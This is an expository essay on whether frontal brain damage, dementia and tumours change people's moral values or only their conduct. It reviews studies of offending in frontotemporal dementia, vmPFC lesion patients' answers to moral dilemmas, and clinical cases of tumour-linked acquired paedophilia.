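In 2005 the neurologist Mario Mendez and his colleagues reported acquired sociopathy in 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia, a count repeated in Mendez's later review, *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions*. The patients had made unwanted sexual advances, broken traffic laws or assaulted people. When the researchers interviewed them, they knew they had done wrong and said they were sorry, but they did nothing about it and showed no concern for the consequences. Damasio would have predicted much the same. But people might also behave this way if they had stopped caring about their victims and still remembered what they were supposed to say to them.

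Ten years later, Madeleine Liljegren and her colleagues looked for offences in a much larger group. They searched 13,477 notes on 2,397 patients of a San Francisco memory clinic for words that suggested a crime, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine. They found offences by 64 of 171 people with bvFTD (37.4%) and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease (7.7%). Veggi and Roveta report that the people with bvFTD had mismanaged money, trespassed, stalked people and urinated in public, among other things, while people with semantic dementia mostly stole, often because an object attracted them. The search could find only offences that somebody had told the clinic about, and doctors who suspect bvFTD probably ask more about misconduct.

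*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of 236,360 people. On average, the studies found criminal behaviour in 52.8% of people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) and 12.3% of people with Alzheimer's disease. The large total overstates the evidence on bvFTD, because 94% of those people had Alzheimer's and only 339 had bvFTD. The difference between the diseases still looks reliable, because in studies that assessed both by the same method, the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's.

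Schroeter and colleagues defined criminal behaviour very broadly, counting anything that harms people or animals or damages property, along with traffic violations, indecent exposure and urinating in public. Many of the studies relied on medical records instead of police files. Most of the offences were minor, but most of the patients who offended had no earlier record, which suggests that the disease was the cause.

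Offending also changes over the course of dementia. A Finnish team compared the medical and police records of about 90,000 people. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease offended more than the general population. After diagnosis they offended less, except for women with frontotemporal dementia, who offended at about the same rate as other women. After diagnosis, police recorded offences by 7.2% of men and 2.0% of women with frontotemporal dementia, and by 2.8% of men and 0.4% of women with Alzheimer's. The comparison with the general population comes from a single register.

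The later fall in offending reflects lost abilities, not a return of respect for other people. Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, describe a man who had worked for one company in Switzerland for over twenty years and was president of a sports club. In his mid-forties he began insulting his children, lost his job, and then blackmailed a former business associate by e-mail for several thousand francs and e-mailed sexual advances to a woman in the club. Two years after the offences he could not hold a proper conversation or use a computer, so the psychiatrists judged him unlikely to reoffend.

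His blackmail is a better test of values than a lewd joke or a speeding fine. He told the psychiatrists he had known he was breaking the law but had put quick profit ahead of the legal consequences, and he wrote one of his victims a letter of apology. The psychiatrists concluded that he could not restrain himself, mainly because emotional blunting had made him indifferent to the risks. But the blackmail took some planning, since he had to think of an accusation, choose a sum to demand and write it down. In the reasoning he reported, he weighed the profit against the penalty and did not consider the person he was threatening.

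### How much other people's pain counts

Experiments are better at separating a patient who no longer minds hurting people from one who minds but can't stop himself, because they let patients decide without temptation or hurry. Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested 26 people with the frontal form of the disease, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. The participants rated 24 acts, such as selling someone a defective car or ignoring a hungry stranger, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). The groups' average totals were 62, 66 and 64, which did not differ significantly.

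Most people in every group also said they would switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one workman instead of five. The groups differed on whether to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Fifteen of the patients with frontotemporal dementia (57.7%) said they would, compared with six of those with Alzheimer's (23.1%) and five of the healthy participants (19.2%). The patients with frontotemporal dementia hardly hesitated and expressed no discomfort.

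People who chose to push explained that they were saving more lives. That is a moral reason, so the answer is poor evidence that the patients cared less about people. It suggests that the thought of killing someone by hand no longer put them off, which again fits Damasio's view.

A recent experiment measured concern for others more directly. Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, gave 23 people with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's a series of 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the patient. The shocks went to the patient in some trials and to another person in others. The researchers described each patient's choices with the equation

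ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more the painful option is worth to the patient. The weight a person gives to pain relative to money is κ, which ranges from 0 (only the money matters) to 1 (only the shocks matter). Someone with a κ of 0.75 will accept one more shock only for more than three extra units of money, while someone with a κ of 0.25 will accept it for anything over a third of a unit.

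For shocks to another person, κ was 0.33 lower in bvFTD than in Alzheimer's, after adjustment for age, sex and general mental ability. Relatives reported that patients with a low κ for other people also broke more rules and showed less empathic concern. These patients also had a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and orbitofrontal area. Their attention and planning scores were unrelated to κ, so they were probably not just confusing the options.

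A weight like this is close to what people ordinarily mean by caring about someone. If a patient calmly accepts a stranger's pain for an amount of money he would once have refused, it is natural to say the stranger matters less to him. But the patients with bvFTD also had a lower κ for shocks to themselves, by 0.32. Phan and colleagues note earlier findings that people with bvFTD mind losing money and smelling unpleasant things less than others do. They may have become less sensitive to bad outcomes of every kind, in which case they have lost concern for others without becoming more selfish. The shocks were also imaginary, and the researchers did not present them as real.

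Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which included people with bvFTD. They conclude that bvFTD weakens moral feeling and consistently makes patients more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, whereas people with Alzheimer's usually keep their aversion to causing harm. "Consistently" is too strong for the studies they list. In one, 26 patients with bvFTD made similar choices to healthy people, but 61.5% of the patients felt "extremely good" after decisions that ought to have been painful. In another, seven patients gave answers that the researchers attributed to kindness, altruism and respect for rules.

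Antoniou, Callahan and colleagues (2024), in *Socioemotional dysfunction and the greater good*, describe a patient who is even harder to call callous. He had bvFTD and clear emotional deficits, yet he strongly favoured sacrificing his own good, or that of people close to him, for everyone's welfare. A person can apparently lose much of his sympathy and keep a demanding principle of benevolence, at least when answering hypothetical questions.

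### Alzheimer's disease and the capacity to value

Gligorov and Langston describe the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease as almost the reverse of those of bvFTD. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they have forgotten much of their past.

Jaworska was answering the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that people with advanced dementia still have pleasures and discomforts but can no longer form opinions about what makes their lives good, because such opinions require a grasp of one's life as a whole. He thought doctors should follow the wishes a patient wrote down while she was well, even if she now seems content and wants to go on living.

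Jaworska replied that valuing requires less than Dworkin supposed. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A smoker may want a cigarette but be delighted to lose the craving, while a mother who values being close to her daughter would think it a mistake to stop wanting that closeness. People also judge themselves by their values, feeling proud when they live up to them and ashamed when they don't. A person can do all this without remembering the previous week. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who took part in a researcher's project. He saw the project as serious scientific work, was proud to contribute, and looked down on the games at his day centre as filler.

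She concluded that carers should help such patients act on the values they still have, even when they can no longer work out how to do so themselves. The argument applies better to mild and moderate Alzheimer's than to the last stages, when it becomes hard to find any pride or conviction in patients.

If Jaworska is right, bvFTD threatens a person's values more than Alzheimer's does, even though a patient with bvFTD may remember his life far better. Her account also suggests that when a patient's conduct changes because he has a new value, he should be ready to defend it, take some pride in living by it, and think it would be a mistake to give it up. If he has only lost an old value, his new behaviour may be no more than appetite or habit. The blackmailer seems to have lost a value, because he never claimed there was anything good about blackmail.

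### New politics, faiths and tastes

The best-known evidence of new values comes from *Neuroanatomy of the self* (Miller, 2001), a study of 72 consecutive patients with frontotemporal dementia. A social psychologist read their records and picked out those whose political, social or religious values had changed dramatically. The American Academy of Neurology's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001) says that a change in style of dress also counted.

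Six of the seven patients whose worst damage was in the right frontal lobe had changed dramatically. Only one of the other 65 patients had changed dramatically, and that patient's worst damage was in the right temporal lobe.

That is a striking difference, but the numbers are small and the method was loose. Miller started the study after noticing such changes in several of his own patients. Medical records would mention a change of politics only if someone had brought it up. A person can also start dressing differently without any change in values.

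Some cases are stronger evidence for this view than others. An estate agent gave up designer clothes for cheap ones with gaudy beads, and French restaurants for fast food. These are changes of taste, and bvFTD often alters what people like to eat. A forty-year-old businessman who had been puritanical about sex became tolerant and experimental. Loss of restraint could explain his own behaviour, but he also urged his children to adopt his new philosophy, which he would have had little reason to do if he had only lost control of himself.

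The conservative woman is a similar case. *A Neurology of the Conservative-Liberal Dimension of Political Ideology* reports that she attacked conservatives, took up animal rights, and began collecting stuffed animals instead of crystal and jewellery. Both she and the businessman promoted their new opinions to other people, so they meet at least part of Jaworska's standard.

The same review suggests how such a conversion might happen. It presents evidence that conservative opinions depend partly on a strong response to threat and disgust, and that regions on the right side of the brain support this response. People with bvFTD respond less to both. A woman who no longer feels uneasy about strangers or disorder may find that her old opinions have lost their appeal and come to hold different ones. If so, losing a feeling can eventually change what a person believes and cares about. The dispute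 with Damasio is then partly about how long the patient has had to adjust.

The explanation is speculative and doesn't cover every case. Research on focal lesions has not found a simple shift to the left, and *Semantic dementia* reports that religious belief intensifies more often in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's.

Some patients develop beliefs that dulled feelings don't seem to explain. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* describes two people with frontotemporal degeneration who acquired rigid new belief systems. One built a complex set of values around positivity and particular features of pigs. The other compulsively pursued themes of positivity and spirituality. These patients clearly gained something, but compulsive behaviour is a symptom of the disease, and a person may perform a ritual because he gets agitated without it rather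 than because he thinks it worthwhile.

New interests raise the same difficulty. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* includes an account of Patrick, a physiotherapist with bvFTD, by Ana, a doctor who was close to him. She remembered him as attentive and gentle, but he became flamboyant and sometimes egocentric, and wore decorated hats and clothes he had altered himself. It is hard to tell whether he had come to value making things or was unable to stop.

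The changes are not always for the worse. *Neurodegenerative Disease and the Experience of Homelessness* describes people with related dementias other than bvFTD who began helping at a women's shelter or feeding homeless people through their churches. Healthy people take up such work too, so the disease may not have caused the change.

There is much better evidence that bvFTD can weaken or remove a value than that it can create one. The experiments and the offences mostly show patients giving less weight to things that used to matter to them. The case for new values depends on a handful of patients, and few published descriptions of them record whether they could explain or defend what they had taken up.

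### Patients who describe the person they used to be

People with bvFTD do not describe their own character reliably, so asking them what they care about may not reveal whether it has changed. In 2005 Katherine Rankin and her colleagues compared patients' descriptions of their own personalities with relatives' descriptions of the patients before the illness and at the time of the study. People with frontotemporal dementia described themselves more favorably than their relatives did. Their self-descriptions matched their earlier personality better than their current one, as if they had stopped updating their idea of themselves when the disease began.

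The comparison depends on relatives' memories, which grief may have made more favourable. Patients can be wrong about the past too, and some exaggerate how badly they behaved before they fell ill. Their self-image also seems to become less detailed. El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022), in *Who am I?*, asked people to write statements beginning "I am". Patients with bvFTD wrote fewer than healthy people, though with a similar mix of physical, social and psychological descriptions.

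Suppose the man who grumbled about his lunch while his wife's wrist was broken calls himself a considerate husband. He may still admire consideration and believe that he shows it, or he may be repeating something that was true of him ten years ago. His claim therefore can't establish that the old value has survived. It does count against the idea that he has adopted a callous outlook, since a man who had come to scorn consideration would be unlikely to boast of it.

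## Whether patients' moral judgements change or only their conduct

If frontal damage removes feeling but leaves values in place, patients should behave worse than before but still give the same answers about what is right. If the damage changes what they care about, their answers should change too. EVR's sensible answers in 1991 supported the first view, but they showed how well he reasoned, and two people can reason equally well towards opposite verdicts. In 2007 two research teams asked patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) for their verdicts, and some of the verdicts were unusual.

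### One life against several

You are the captain of a submarine beneath an iceberg. An explosion has left you with little oxygen and badly injured a crew member, who will die whatever you do. The others will have enough oxygen to reach the surface only if you shoot him now. Would you shoot him?

Psychologists call this a high-conflict dilemma. Most people recoil from shooting a wounded man, but if the captain refuses, the whole crew dies. Healthy people hesitate over such dilemmas and disagree about the answers. In a low-conflict dilemma, the act is just as upsetting to think about, but there is little reason to do it. In one example, a driver finds an injured hiker who will probably lose his leg without a lift to hospital, and must decide whether to leave him at the roadside to keep blood off the car's leather seats.

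Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 scenarios to six people whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood, 12 people with damage to brain areas that matter less for emotion, and 12 healthy people. None of the six vmPFC patients had normal skin responses to disturbing pictures, and five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, judging by clinical interviews and their families' reports.

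Eighteen of the scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal", such as switching a runaway trolley to another track. The other 21 were "personal", meaning they involved doing something directly to somebody. Of these, 8 were low-conflict and 13 were high-conflict.

The vmPFC patients, healthy people and people with other brain damage answered alike on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. The vmPFC patients also rejected the harmful act in every low-conflict dilemma, as nearly everyone else did. They differed only on the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, where their odds of agreeing to the act were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. They were more likely to agree in each of the 13.

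Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found similar results in seven patients and 12 healthy people. The patients also approved of the harmful acts more quickly than the healthy people did, perhaps because they had less reluctance to overcome.

Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, recorded skin conductance during the dilemmas to measure what patients felt while deciding, which neither earlier team had done. Healthy people began to sweat before they approved of harming someone directly, but vmPFC patients did not. Among the healthy people, those with stronger responses approved of fewer such acts.

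This is the most direct evidence that feeling influences moral judgement as well as conduct. The correlation among healthy people may arise because the opinion causes the sweating, an objection that also applies to the skin responses in the gambling task. The patients' results are harder to explain this way, because the lesion came before their unusual answers. But the lesion may have dulled their sweating and altered their judgement by separate routes.

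Damasio co-authored the 2007 Iowa study, and its result fits his theory that feelings guide choices. It doesn't fit the simpler idea that his patients judge as they always did and only fail to act on their judgements. If a feeling helps to produce moral judgements, a lesion that removes the feeling will also change some of those judgements.

### Concern for the many or indifference to the one

The Iowa team called their patients' answers "utilitarian", after the ethical theory that the right act is the one with the best results for everybody. In 2008 the philosophers Kahane and Shackel objected, in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, that many of the scenarios did not offer a utilitarian choice. They had asked five professional moral philosophers to sort the scenarios, and the five found that only 8 of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas clearly set the best overall result against a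 duty, and that two of the low-conflict ones did too. The Iowa team had sorted the dilemmas by how healthy people responded to them rather than by their content.

In reply to Kahane and Shackel, the Iowa team reanalysed their data using the philosophers' classification. Fifteen scenarios now counted as offering a utilitarian choice. In these, the vmPFC patients chose the option with the better overall result 71% of the time, compared with 51% for healthy people and 49% for people with other brain damage. In nine scenarios that set self-interest against duty, the patients agreed to the selfish act 6% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% for the other two groups.

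So the pattern holds, but "utilitarian" may still describe it badly, because a person can reach the same answer in two ways. She may feel the full horror of shooting the crewman and decide, after thinking hard, that she has to do it anyway. Or she may feel very little horror and choose to save the larger number of people without any inner conflict.

Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, found signs of both cold and calculating utilitarians among 16 healthy volunteers. People who enjoy effortful thinking chose to sacrifice one person to save several more often than others (a correlation of 0.51). So did people who scored high on psychoticism, a personality trait that includes low empathy and disregard for social norms (0.58). The two traits were almost unrelated to each other. In the second group, utilitarian answers were associated with lower activity in the subgenual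 cingulate cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to guilt and that vmPFC lesions usually reach. Sixteen people are too few to estimate any correlation precisely, but the vmPFC patients, who answer quickly and whose palms stay dry, look much more like the cold kind of utilitarian than the calculating kind.

This difference matters for whether patients' values change, because coming to believe in the greater good means gaining a value, whereas minding killing less is only a loss. A believer in the greater good should also be ready to give up his own money or comfort for strangers, but the standard dilemmas hardly test this because the person who is harmed is nearly always someone else. The man with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) who favoured sacrificing his own good for everyone's welfare is more plausibly a utilitarian than any of the Iowa patients.

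Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients give normal answers on easy cases because they rely on rules they learned before the damage. One rule forbids hurting people, and another favours saving as many as possible. The rule against hurting people is enough for a patient to reject leaving the hiker at the roadside. In the submarine case the two rules conflict, and the patient lacks the feeling that would normally weigh against the shooting. Kahane and Shackel doubted this explanation, because a patient who would shoot the crewman is breaking one of the most familiar rules. Koenigs and colleagues would need to explain why patients so often follow the rule about saving more people instead, and they did not.

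Patients with vmPFC damage still said that they would not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. Their answers to such easy cases count against the idea that the damage makes people regard others as worthless, but these cases are too easy to detect a partial loss of concern. A man could lose most of his concern for strangers and still say that a stranger's leg is worth more than a car seat. The choices between money and electric shocks that revealed a lower weight on other people's pain in bvFTD are more sensitive, because they measure how much money patients would trade against that pain.

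### Failed attempts to harm

A woman stirs white powder into her friend's coffee. She may believe it is sugar or poison, and either way she may be right or wrong. The four possible stories are a harmless act, an accident, a murder and a failed attempt at murder. Most people condemn the failed attempt severely, usually more than the accident, even though the friend comes to no harm.

In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (2010), Young, Bechara and colleagues tested nine people with vmPFC damage, seven with brain damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Each participant read 24 stories of this kind, six of each type, and rated what the character did from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

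The vmPFC patients rated harmless acts, accidents and successful crimes much as the other groups did, but they were far more lenient about failed attempts. All nine rated a failed attempt to do harm as more permissible than an accident that did harm, while the other groups tended slightly toward the opposite judgement.

This result is harder to reconcile with unchanged values than the answers to dilemmas are. A failed poisoning saves nobody, so concern for the greater good gives no reason to judge it leniently. Attempted murder is also clearly illegal and widely considered wrong, so a patient relying on learned rules should have condemned it.

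The patients had noticed what the characters were trying to do. They rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, and accidents as more excusable than deliberate harm, and both judgements require keeping track of what each character believed. They were also no slower than other people, which makes general confusion an unlikely explanation.

Young and colleagues think the patients knew about the intention but felt nothing about it. An intention is invisible, unlike a concrete event such as a friend's injury, so a reader has to produce a feeling about it from thought alone. Earlier experiments suggest that vmPFC patients find this difficult, though nobody measured their feelings while they read these stories. Five of the nine patients had also taken part in the 2007 Iowa study, so the two results are not fully independent.

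In both experiments the patients' verdicts depended heavily on how many people were hurt and rather little on what anyone intended or who did the killing. This is a real but limited change in moral judgement. A man who shrugs off an attempt on his brother's life because it failed may still care a great deal whether his brother lives. But he no longer blames people for malice as most of us do, and such blame is part of what we ordinarily mean by having moral values.

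### Damage to the hippocampus

Damage to the hippocampus can also alter answers to moral dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested five men in whom brain inflammation had shrunk the hippocampus on both sides. To respond deontologically is to refuse to break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, whatever the benefits. The men had poor memories but normal intelligence, and their vmPFC looked healthy on scans. They answered the same 50 scenarios as the Iowa patients.

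In the high-conflict dilemmas, the five men agreed to the harmful act 34% of the time, compared with 65% for 11 healthy men of similar age and ability. The two groups did not differ on any other type of scenario. Afterwards, the patients said they had gone almost entirely by gut feeling. The healthy men said they had felt the same revulsion at first, but then pictured the scene in detail and thought about the people who would survive.

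People with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining scenes, so McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not picture the rescued crew vividly enough to offset their horror at the shooting. The patients' skin responses were stronger than those of the healthy men, which seems to support this explanation. But they were stronger for every type of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so the patients may just have found the whole session stressful.

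However, Carl Craver and colleagues, also in 2016, found no such shift in patients whose damage included the hippocampus. Craver's team had asked what was morally acceptable, while the London team had asked "Would you?" Some of Craver's patients may also have had damage to the amygdala, which could have weakened their emotional response.

If the London result is right, a change in patients' answers may not reflect a change in their values. On that account, the five men had lost an ability that people use to apply their values to unfamiliar cases, rather than coming to value human life more or adopting an ethics of strict rules. Something similar may be true of vmPFC patients, who also have difficulty imagining scenes. No one has asked vmPFC patients how they reach their answers to these dilemmas, which is surprising given how much researchers have inferred from those answers.

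The vmPFC patients in Iowa agreed to about 70% of the high-conflict acts, and the odds ratio of 4.7 implies that healthy people there agreed to roughly a third. The healthy men in London therefore answered almost like the Iowa patients, while the Londoners with hippocampal damage answered like healthy Iowans. The London volunteers were all men and took the test years later in another country, and any of these differences might have affected the scores. A high score by itself is therefore not a symptom, though each study's comparison with its own volunteers still holds.

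### Damage in infancy and damage in adulthood

People who suffer vmPFC damage in adulthood still reject selfish harm when asked about it, but people who suffer similar damage early in life often do not. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had acquired their lesions before the age of 16 months. Like people injured in adulthood, they had normal basic intellectual abilities but were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions, and they responded little to punishment or attempts to correct their behaviour.

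Their moral reasoning, though, was poor, while EVR's was sound. The University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* reports that the researchers put the pair's reasoning at the level of a ten-year-old. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the damage had kept the two from ever learning complex moral rules, and compared the outcome to psychopathy.

Two cases are not many, and at least one other person with early prefrontal damage grew up without significant social impairment. But in 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger group. They put simple questions about self-interest to people whose vmPFC had been damaged while they were growing up. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, from the University of Iowa, gives the example of lying on a tax return to save money for a struggling family. The patients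 were more willing than other people to break moral rules or hurt somebody for their own benefit, and people with psychopathy gave similar answers. Patients whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood rejected the self-serving acts as firmly as healthy people did.

The comparison supports Roskies's suggestion that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. A child who snatches a toy and sees his sister cry normally feels bad, and after this has happened enough times, he comes to judge snatching wrong whether or not he feels bad. A child with early vmPFC damage may hear the rule just as often but never have that feeling, so that for him the rule remains only a way to avoid trouble.

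This only partly supports the view that adult patients retain their values, because a patient may keep a moral belief but stop caring about it. Patients with early damage can't show whether that happens, because they never formed adult values.

Researchers could learn more by testing whether adult patients can form new moral convictions. Suppose a man with vmPFC damage learns for the first time how a farm he buys from treats its workers. If he becomes indignant and shops elsewhere, his capacity to value things is less impaired than his skin responses suggest. None of the dilemma studies looked for anything like this.

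### What answers to dilemmas can measure

Part of the problem is that Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you?", which invites people to predict their own conduct as much as to judge what is right. A healthy participant might think he ought to shoot the crewman but answer no because he knows he could never pull the trigger. A vmPFC patient might agree that he ought to shoot but answer yes because he correctly expects that nothing would hold him back, so the two could give different answers while holding the same values. The study of failed attempts is better evidence that judgement itself changes, because it asked how permissible someone else's act was.

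Answers to hypothetical questions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Damasio and his colleagues stressed this about the 2007 study, according to an article on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. The situations in which EVR ruined himself did not resemble the submarine dilemma, and some patients who reject selfish acts when answering such questions seem selfish to the families who live with them.

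The most serious gap is that nobody had tested these patients before their injuries. In each study, researchers compared the patients with other people and inferred that the patients used to answer as those people do. The London and Iowa figures suggest that individual answers vary enough for a group of six or nine patients to differ from its comparison group partly by luck. The nine patients in the study by Young and colleagues had also lived with their damage for 3 to 34 years. Some of the apparent effect of the lesion might come from years of lost jobs and broken marriages, which could harden anyone's opinions.

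Testing patients before and after planned surgery could avoid some of these problems. Four of those nine patients, and two of the six in the 2007 study, had lesions from surgery to remove a tumour. There is usually time for a few hours of questions before such an operation. Researchers could give patients the dilemmas, the stories about failed attempts and some choices with real money at stake, then repeat them several months after surgery. People awaiting surgery on other parts of the brain could take the same tests as a comparison, because a serious operation may change someone's outlook whichever part of the brain is involved, and because remembering their earlier answers may affect their later ones.

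In the second session, the researcher could also show patients their answers from the first and ask what they think of them now, which researchers have not been able to do in any existing study. Suppose a woman said before her operation that she could not shoot the crewman, and afterwards says that she would. She might call her first answer squeamish and defend the new one, which would suggest that she now sees the matter differently. Or she might say that the first answer was right and that she doesn't know why it no longer comes to her, in which case she has kept the old value but lost the feeling that went with it. The first session would still be an imperfect baseline, because a tumour large enough to need removing may have been pressing on her frontal lobes for years. Her family would have to say what she was like before it grew.

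## Whether the old character returns when the physical cause is removed

Researchers rarely have test results from before the damage, but they can sometimes observe whether a patient goes back to being the person his family knew after doctors remove the cause, for example by cutting out a tumour, stopping a drug or switching off an electrode.

Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, define a difference-making cause as an event without which the effect would not have happened. Finding a tumour on a scan does not prove that it caused a person's conduct in this sense. A man of forty who starts behaving badly may also be drinking or unhappy at home, and a slow-growing tumour may have been in his brain for years with little effect. If he recovers soon after surgeons remove it, the drinking or unhappiness could explain the recovery only if it ended at about the same time. If he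 then relapses when the tumour grows back and recovers again after a second operation, coincidence becomes very hard to believe.

Removing the tumour provides less evidence about how it changed the patient. A patient who recovers may have regained a value, a feeling or only his self-control, and these can look much the same to his family.

### The schoolteacher and the paediatrician

In 2000 a forty-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting pornography, much of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him. He failed a rehabilitation programme because he kept propositioning people. The day before his sentencing he walked into an emergency room with a headache and thoughts of suicide. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes what followed. A scan showed a tumour the size of an egg pressing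 on his right frontal lobe, and surgeons removed it within days. His behaviour improved, he completed a treatment programme, and he eventually moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly regrew and he started collecting pornography again. The urges subsided again after another operation.

Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, the neurologists who saw him, published the case in 2003. They reported that the headaches and the collecting came back before a scan found the tumor had regrown, so he was not reacting to that news. The threat of prison also doesn't explain his recovery well, since it had failed to restrain him before the first operation.

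The teacher knew that his conduct was wrong. He told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, and according to the case report, he tried to hide what he was doing. Swerdlow remarked that the man did not think anything was wrong with him. He seems to have condemned the acts without seeing himself as ill or out of control.

*An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2016) describes a 64-year-old paediatrician who was caught behaving sexually towards a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office, with the door wide open. He did not appear to grasp how serious this was, morally or legally. He had been married for over forty years, was highly respected, and had no history of similar behaviour. His wife had noticed irritability for about two years and later some odd lapses, such as stealing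 postcards from museum shops. Doctors who examined him while he was under house arrest found tunnel vision, double vision and fits of crying, and he did badly on tests of moral reasoning and of recognising other people's emotions.

The cause was a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumour that starts in the bone at the base of the skull. It measured four centimetres by three and pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex and on the hypothalamus, which is involved in sexual drive. After surgeons removed it, all the abnormalities receded, including the urges and the poor moral reasoning.

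Sartori and colleagues think pressure on the hypothalamus changed what attracted the patient, pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex removed his restraint, and neither would have been enough alone. The surgery can't confirm this, because it relieved pressure on both structures at once. The schoolteacher's tumour was orbitofrontal, so damage to the hypothalamus is probably not necessary in every case.

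The return of the paediatrician's moral reasoning matters more for the question of values. Sartori and colleagues do not mention anyone having to reteach him why children need protecting. Most likely, whatever sustained his old judgements was still in his brain but the pressure had stopped it from working.

Results on such tests call for caution because a man facing trial has a motive to do badly before treatment and well afterwards. In *Acquired Pedophilia*, Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023) surveyed 13 researchers who had published cases of this kind, and then a group of journal editors. Both groups agreed that patients can fake poor test results, but not most neurological signs or a brain scan.

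Less alarming changes can reverse as well. *Transience of Dysexecutive Syndrome But Permanence of Motor Deficits* describes a woman of 66 with a recurrent meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Over ten months she became detached and irritable, swore uncontrollably, threw things, and ate whenever she saw food, even straight after a meal. Her conduct recovered, but her physical weakness did not. *Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms Associated With a Frontal Lobe Tumor* describes another patient, whose psychiatric symptoms cleared almost immediately after surgery. Most people with that type of tumour recover slowly, which gives them time to relearn old habits, but this patient recovered too quickly for that.

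Nobody knows how often the old character returns. Journals are more likely to publish a dramatic recovery than an operation that left the patient unchanged. Patrick Kelly, the head of neurosurgery at New York University's medical centre, told reporters that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one turn somebody into a paedophile.

Many tumours also don't allow a clear test of whether removing the cause restores the old character. *When forensic psychiatry clashes with jurisdiction* (2026) describes a man charged with threats and slander in 2022, when a brain scan looked normal. More serious allegations followed, and in 2024 a scan showed a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The cancer may have been too small to see in 2022, or his first offences may have had another cause. Surgery would be unlikely to show which, because a glioblastoma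 grows into the surrounding tissue and surgeons can't remove all of it.

### Whether the desire was new

Clinicians use the term "acquired paedophilia" for sexual behaviour towards children that begins after brain disease, although the patient may not have acquired a new desire. The disease might instead have released an attraction that he had always hidden or resisted. Or it might have left him so unrestrained and unselective that he approaches whoever is there, with no special attraction to children.

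Burns thought the schoolteacher's tumour might have released existing urges, but added that "we just don't know". According to the case report, the man had been strongly interested in pornography since adolescence, though he denied any earlier attraction to children.

Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues (2021), in *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders*, reviewed 19 published cases of paedophilia that began after brain damage. All 19 patients had poor impulse control in general, and seven were hypersexual. Moral judgement or social understanding was impaired in nine and intact in four, with no information on the other six. The lesions were in many places, but almost all of those places connect to one network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. The team also combined scans of 436 men whose paedophilia had no known neurological cause and found no consistent abnormality.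 In such men the attraction usually appears in adolescence, and those who offend tend to plan, whereas the brain-damaged patients started late and acted carelessly. For these reasons, the review treats the acquired form as a separate disorder.

Scarpazza's team also doubts that brain damage merely releases a hidden attraction. They suggest that the behaviour requires failures of both impulse control and social understanding, whereas releasing a hidden urge would require only the loss of impulse control. This doesn't fit their own data very well, because four patients, including the schoolteacher, had intact moral judgement.

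*The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) collected 64 cases of paedophilic behaviour after brain damage. The patients were on average 53 when the behaviour began, and most also did other impulsive things, such as stealing, overeating or making sexual advances to adults. Joyal argues that they had lost restraint or become hypersexual rather than developed a new sexual interest. On this account, a healthy brain stops attraction to unsuitable people before it gets very far, and the damage prevents it from doing so.

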